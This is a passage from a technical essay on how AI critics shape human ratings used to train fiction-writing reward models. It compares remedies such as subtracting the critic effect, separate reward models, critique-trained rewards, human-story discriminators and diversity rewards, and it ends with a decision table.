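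The developer can also use the unassisted share to estimate the critic term and remove it. In the running example, where critiques raise the tidy share from 50% to 60%, subtracting the critic term of 0.405 brings the reward difference back to 0. A writer that starts with tidy endings in half its stories should then stay at 50%.

The corrected figure is the assisted difference minus the gap between the assisted and unassisted differences, which is just the unassisted difference. Assisted ratings therefore add no information about endings, however many the developer has, and the precision depends on the unassisted sample. If 400 of 4,000 judgements are unassisted and those 400 split evenly, the 95% range for the reward difference is about 0.2 either side of zero. The writer's share of tidy endings could then be anywhere from 40% to 60% at a beta of 0.5, or from 12% to 88% at a beta of 0.1.

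The correction fails more seriously if the critic has also found real flaws. Suppose the 60% comes from ordinary pairs, and in a fifth of them the open-ended story contains a contradiction that unassisted raters miss. With critiques, raters choose the tidy story in 80% of the pairs with a contradiction and 55% of the others, which averages 60%. The true taste effect is the 5-point shift in the pairs without a contradiction, or 0.201 in log-odds. The table shows how often raters choose the tidy story and what the reward would predict after each correction.

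| Pairs | Unassisted | With critiques | After subtracting 0.405 | After subtracting 0.201 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both stories sound (80% of pairs) | 50% | 55% | 45% | 50% |
| Open-ended story has a contradiction (20%) | 50% | 80% | 73% | 77% |
| All pairs | 50% | 60% | 50% | 55% |

Subtracting the whole 0.405 overcorrects, even though it returns the overall figure to about 50%. The reward then favours open endings among sound stories, and at a beta of 0.1 the writer's share of tidy endings would fall from 50% to 11%. Subtracting 0.201 removes the taste effect and keeps the penalty for the contradiction. The developer can find that smaller number only by measuring the critic pull on pairs that readers have confirmed are sound.

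This method corrects only the traits that the developer thought to measure. To cover the others, the developer could add a second output to the reward model, use it when predicting assisted ratings, and switch it off when scoring the writer's stories. That output would absorb everything the critiques changed, including the attention raters paid to real contradictions, so switching it off would also remove the critiques' useful effects. The first method has the same weakness, but here it is harder to see. Searches found no published test of either method on fiction.

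### Separate rewards for separate readers

Using a separate reward model for each readership addresses a different problem: pooling ratings can hide strong preferences or let the larger group decide. Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, combined five datasets covering 1,471 stories and 101 readers. They measured 17 features of each story, such as sentence length, readability and how much the emotion varied, and trained a small model for each reader to predict which of two stories that reader had rated higher.

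The readers fell into two groups. The mostly non-expert group gave more weight to readability and richness of language, while the mostly expert group cared more about the development of themes, variety of expression and the story's emotional arc. But each dataset used only one kind of reader, so part of the difference may come from the stories or the rating scales.

Marco and colleagues also found that a method that lets features interact predicted readers' choices better than one that only adds up their effects. This is a reason to be cautious about subtraction, which assumes that a tidy ending has the same value in every story.

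Training a separate reward model for each group requires enough ratings from each, and it doesn't remove the critic's influence. If experts and general readers both read critic A's comments, the developer may get two reward models with the same preference for tidy endings. Separate models help most when each group also provides ratings made without the critic.

### Learning from human critiques

People can also write the critiques. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, trained reward models that write a critique of two answers and then choose one. They used 60,000 pairs with a recorded preference, including story pairs from LitBench, and 12,000 of the pairs had a human-written critique.

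A separate model learned from the human critiques to list the points that a good critique of a given pair should make. A checker then marked each point as correctly covered, missing or wrong. If m, u and e are the numbers of points in those three categories,

critique score = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

A critique that covers three points correctly, omits one and gets one wrong scores 6/9, or 0.67. The reward model received no reward for a wrong choice, however good its critique. For a right choice it received 1 plus the critique score multiplied by a weight, so a lucky guess with a poor critique received less than a well-reasoned choice.

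With a 12-billion-parameter model, the full method raised accuracy on LitBench from 67.0% to 69.6%, while rewarding only correct choices resulted in 66.7%. On a test of writing quality taken from *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, the full method scored 65.2%, compared with 61.9% for rewarding only correct choices. When Li and colleagues removed the reward for critique quality, LitBench accuracy fell to 67.2%, and the share of correct choices that rested on critiques GPT-5.5 judged unreliable rose from 17% to 26%.

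The gain for fiction is modest. DPO, which learned only from the preferences, reached 69.3% on LitBench, while Fein and colleagues reached 78% by training on a much larger set of story pairs. But the approach is attractive here because raters write their own critiques and see no AI comments on the story.

Li and colleagues still had an AI model, Qwen3.7-Max, turn the human critiques into lists of points, and this step can drop a reader's odd but interesting objection. The critiques also came from HelpSteer3, a general dataset, so nobody yet knows how much critiques by fiction readers would add. Li and colleagues used their reward model to train an assistant, which improved on general tests, but they did not use it to train a fiction-writing model. If a developer later shows the reward model's critiques to raters, the reward model will need the same audit as any other critic.

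### Pulling the writer towards human stories

At the training stage, the reward keeps its critic term and the developer adds something to oppose it. A stronger KL penalty is the obvious choice, but it slows every change, including the good ones. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, tried adding human examples. Alongside the writer they trained a discriminator, a model that estimates the probability that a person wrote a given story. The writer's reward was

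reward = (1 if the story beats a human story, otherwise 0) × probability that a person wrote it

The discriminator keeps learning as the writing model changes. If too many of the model's stories share a habit, the habit becomes a sign of machine writing and the reward for it falls. Damani and colleagues gave the discriminator short descriptions of each story's plot, style and tone instead of the full text, which had led it to rely on length and made training unstable.

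In one experiment, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on 25,000 prompts with well-received stories from a Reddit writing forum. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite compared the stories during training, and GPT-5.5 compared them in the final test. The share of the model's stories that beat human ones rose from 2% to 22%. Training without the discriminator raised that share slightly more, but more than half of the resulting stories had an ominous tone, compared with about 10% of human stories. About 30% were overwritten, compared with almost none from the other methods. The discriminator kept the model's stories more varied and closer to the mix found in human stories.

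Damani and colleagues also tried three strengths of KL penalty without the discriminator. Even the strongest left the stories further from human ones than training with the discriminator did, and it limited the gain in win rate. They suggest that the penalty works on individual tokens, while properties such as tone belong to the whole story. A model's stories can become gloomier through words to which the reference model also assigns high probability.

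AI models made all the quality judgements, so the experiment doesn't show what readers would think or how the method would work with critique-assisted ratings. The formula gives some idea of the latter. Suppose assisted raters replace the AI judge and prefer a tidy ending to an open one 60% of the time, and half of the human stories end tidily. A tidy story from the writer would win 50% of its comparisons with tidy human stories and 60% with open-ended ones, or 55% overall. An open-ended story would win 45%.

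If a share p of the writer's stories are tidy, an ideal discriminator gives a tidy story a probability of 0.5/(0.5 + p) of being human. For an open-ended story, the probability is 0.5/(1.5 − p). The writer stops changing when both kinds earn the same reward:

0.55 × 0.5/(0.5 + p) = 0.45 × 0.5/(1.5 − p)

This gives p = 0.6. Without the discriminator or a KL penalty, the writer would move towards 100%. The method therefore reduces the effect of the critic's taste on the writer but doesn't remove it. It fails to do even this if the short descriptions leave out the endings, because the discriminator then can't detect that every brother comes home. The human examples also introduce the taste of people who vote on Reddit stories.

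### Rewarding variety across a group

In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation*, Solati Dehkordi and Lampos (2026) rewarded the writing model for producing different stories from the same prompt. They first trained a base model on 18 million tokens of novels and stories, then restored part of its ability to follow instructions. In the second phase, the model wrote ten stories for each prompt, and an AI judge labelled each story's genre, style and tone. Stories scored higher when the labels were spread evenly across the ten and when the stories didn't reuse each other's names.

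With three possible tones, the most even split of ten stories is four, three and three. If eight are sombre and two are humorous, each sombre story scores 0.33 for tone and each humorous one scores 0.83. A story can earn this variety reward only if it passes a quality threshold based on whether it follows the prompt, avoids comments about itself and is complete. The threshold keeps the writing model from being rewarded for stories that are varied but poor.

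For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the average variety score rose from 0.378 to 0.705. The average distance in meaning between stories, which the training didn't reward, rose from 0.125 to 0.226, compared with 0.297 for human stories. Three people rated sets of five stories for each of 30 prompts. They gave the method 3.87 out of 5 for diversity and 4.02 for quality, while two earlier methods scored 2.95 and 2.82 for diversity. One of the earlier methods matched its quality score and the other scored far lower. The human test didn't include the original model, so it doesn't show how much readers would notice the change.

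The model's stories became more varied mainly in the ways that were rewarded. When Solati Dehkordi and Lampos rewarded distance in meaning instead, that distance reached 0.230, but tone became hardly more varied and style became less varied. The main method's labels didn't cover endings, so a model could write a ghost story, a comedy and a war story with different names in each, and end all of them with a reunion. The completeness check might encourage this if the judge mistakes an open ending for an unfinished story.

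The developer could add endings to the list, but requiring an even spread would push the writer towards half tidy and half open endings even if readers strongly preferred one kind. Using human examples would at least make the target the proportions found in human writing.

This evidence suggests that both methods vary stories around the critic's taste more than they remove it, because neither changes the preference in the reward. A developer can test this by training an assisted writer and an unassisted writer with the same variety method, then comparing their stories, including on traits the method doesn't reward. If the assisted writer still explains its characters' feelings more often, the critic's taste is still influencing the stories, even though they look more varied.

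### When a critic improves taste

All these remedies treat unassisted ratings as the standard, and a defender of critics could object that those ratings don't deserve that status. Zhang and colleagues found signs that raters favour familiar text, and general readers and trained writers disagree about what is good. Expert taste is also learned, and people often come to like a difficult book because a teacher or reviewer showed them how to read it. If the critic explains that the footsteps leave two endings possible, and that the woman's fear suits both, a rater may see for the first time why story A stops there. Subtracting that effect would remove the critic's most useful contribution and train the writer to please people who had missed the point.

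The objection is right that unassisted taste, though a baseline for measuring change, has no special claim to be correct. It also shows that not every shift in preference between sound stories is a taste effect, since a comment can reveal a merit as well as a fault. But critic A pushes raters towards the tidy ending, and the objection gives no reason to expect critics in general to favour unusual work. Lane and colleagues saw signs of the opposite when people screened unconventional proposals. A developer who wants a critic to educate raters should therefore say beforehand what the raters should learn.

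How raters judge new stories after they stop using the critic would decide the matter. The developer could randomly assign people to rate stories for several weeks with critic A, critic B or no critic, wait a month, and then have everyone rate the same unfamiliar stories without comments. The delay matters because persuasion can fade, as it did after the conversations in Hackenburg and colleagues' study.

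Some of the new stories should be unusual works that experienced readers consider good without having seen either critic's comments. Others should be equally strange but empty, like Heilig's ornate nonsense. Raters who have learned to read better should choose the good unusual stories more often than the no-critic group does, without growing fonder of the empty ones. If they like both kinds more, they have learned to admire strangeness. If critic A's raters now prefer tidy endings and critic B's prefer open ones, each group has picked up its critic's taste.

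Searches found no study of whether AI critics teach readers anything lasting about fiction. The claim that a critic improves taste is therefore still a hypothesis, and a developer shouldn't use it to explain away a shift that favors the model's writing.

### Whether to continue

The developer should decide how much change in the writer is acceptable before looking at the results. If the limit is a rise in tidy endings from 50% to 60%, the formula for the trained writer requires a critic term below 0.405 × beta. At a beta of 0.5, that allows a shift of about 5 points in the ratings, which takes roughly 1,560 independent judgements per group to detect. At a beta of 0.1, it allows only 1 point, which takes about 39,000. A small rating test could miss a shift of that size, and few developers could afford a large enough one. When the penalty is weak, they should instead train small writers on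 assisted and unassisted ratings and compare the stories.

The table assumes that the developer has run the randomised test with planted flaws and with pairs of sound stories.

| Result | Decision |
|---|---|
| Critiques don't help raters notice planted flaws | Stop using this critic and train on unassisted ratings |
| Critiques help, and the taste effect is clearly within the limit | Continue, with a random share of ratings unassisted |
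| Critiques help, but the estimate of the taste effect is too rough to compare with the limit | Collect more pairs of sound stories before training |
| Critic A exceeds the limit and critic B doesn't | Change to critic B, if it finds flaws about as well |
| Both critics exceed the limit | Confine them to checkable matters and repeat the test |
| Critiques still exceed the limit, but subtracting the effect measured on sound pairs makes the reward match new unassisted choices | Keep the existing assisted ratings, with the correction |
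| The corrected reward still doesn't match those choices | Discard the assisted ratings |

The developer can reasonably make an exception to the limit if the delayed test shows that raters have learned to recognise good unusual work. The developer would then be choosing the raters' changed judgement as the baseline, and should say so.

Discarding the ratings also means discarding the reward model fitted to them and returning to a version of the writing model from before it was trained on that reward, because correcting the reward won't by itself undo the change in endings. The confirmed contradictions are worth keeping. The contradiction about the brother's missing hand is in story B whichever novella the rater preferred, so the developer can still use it to train a better continuity checker.
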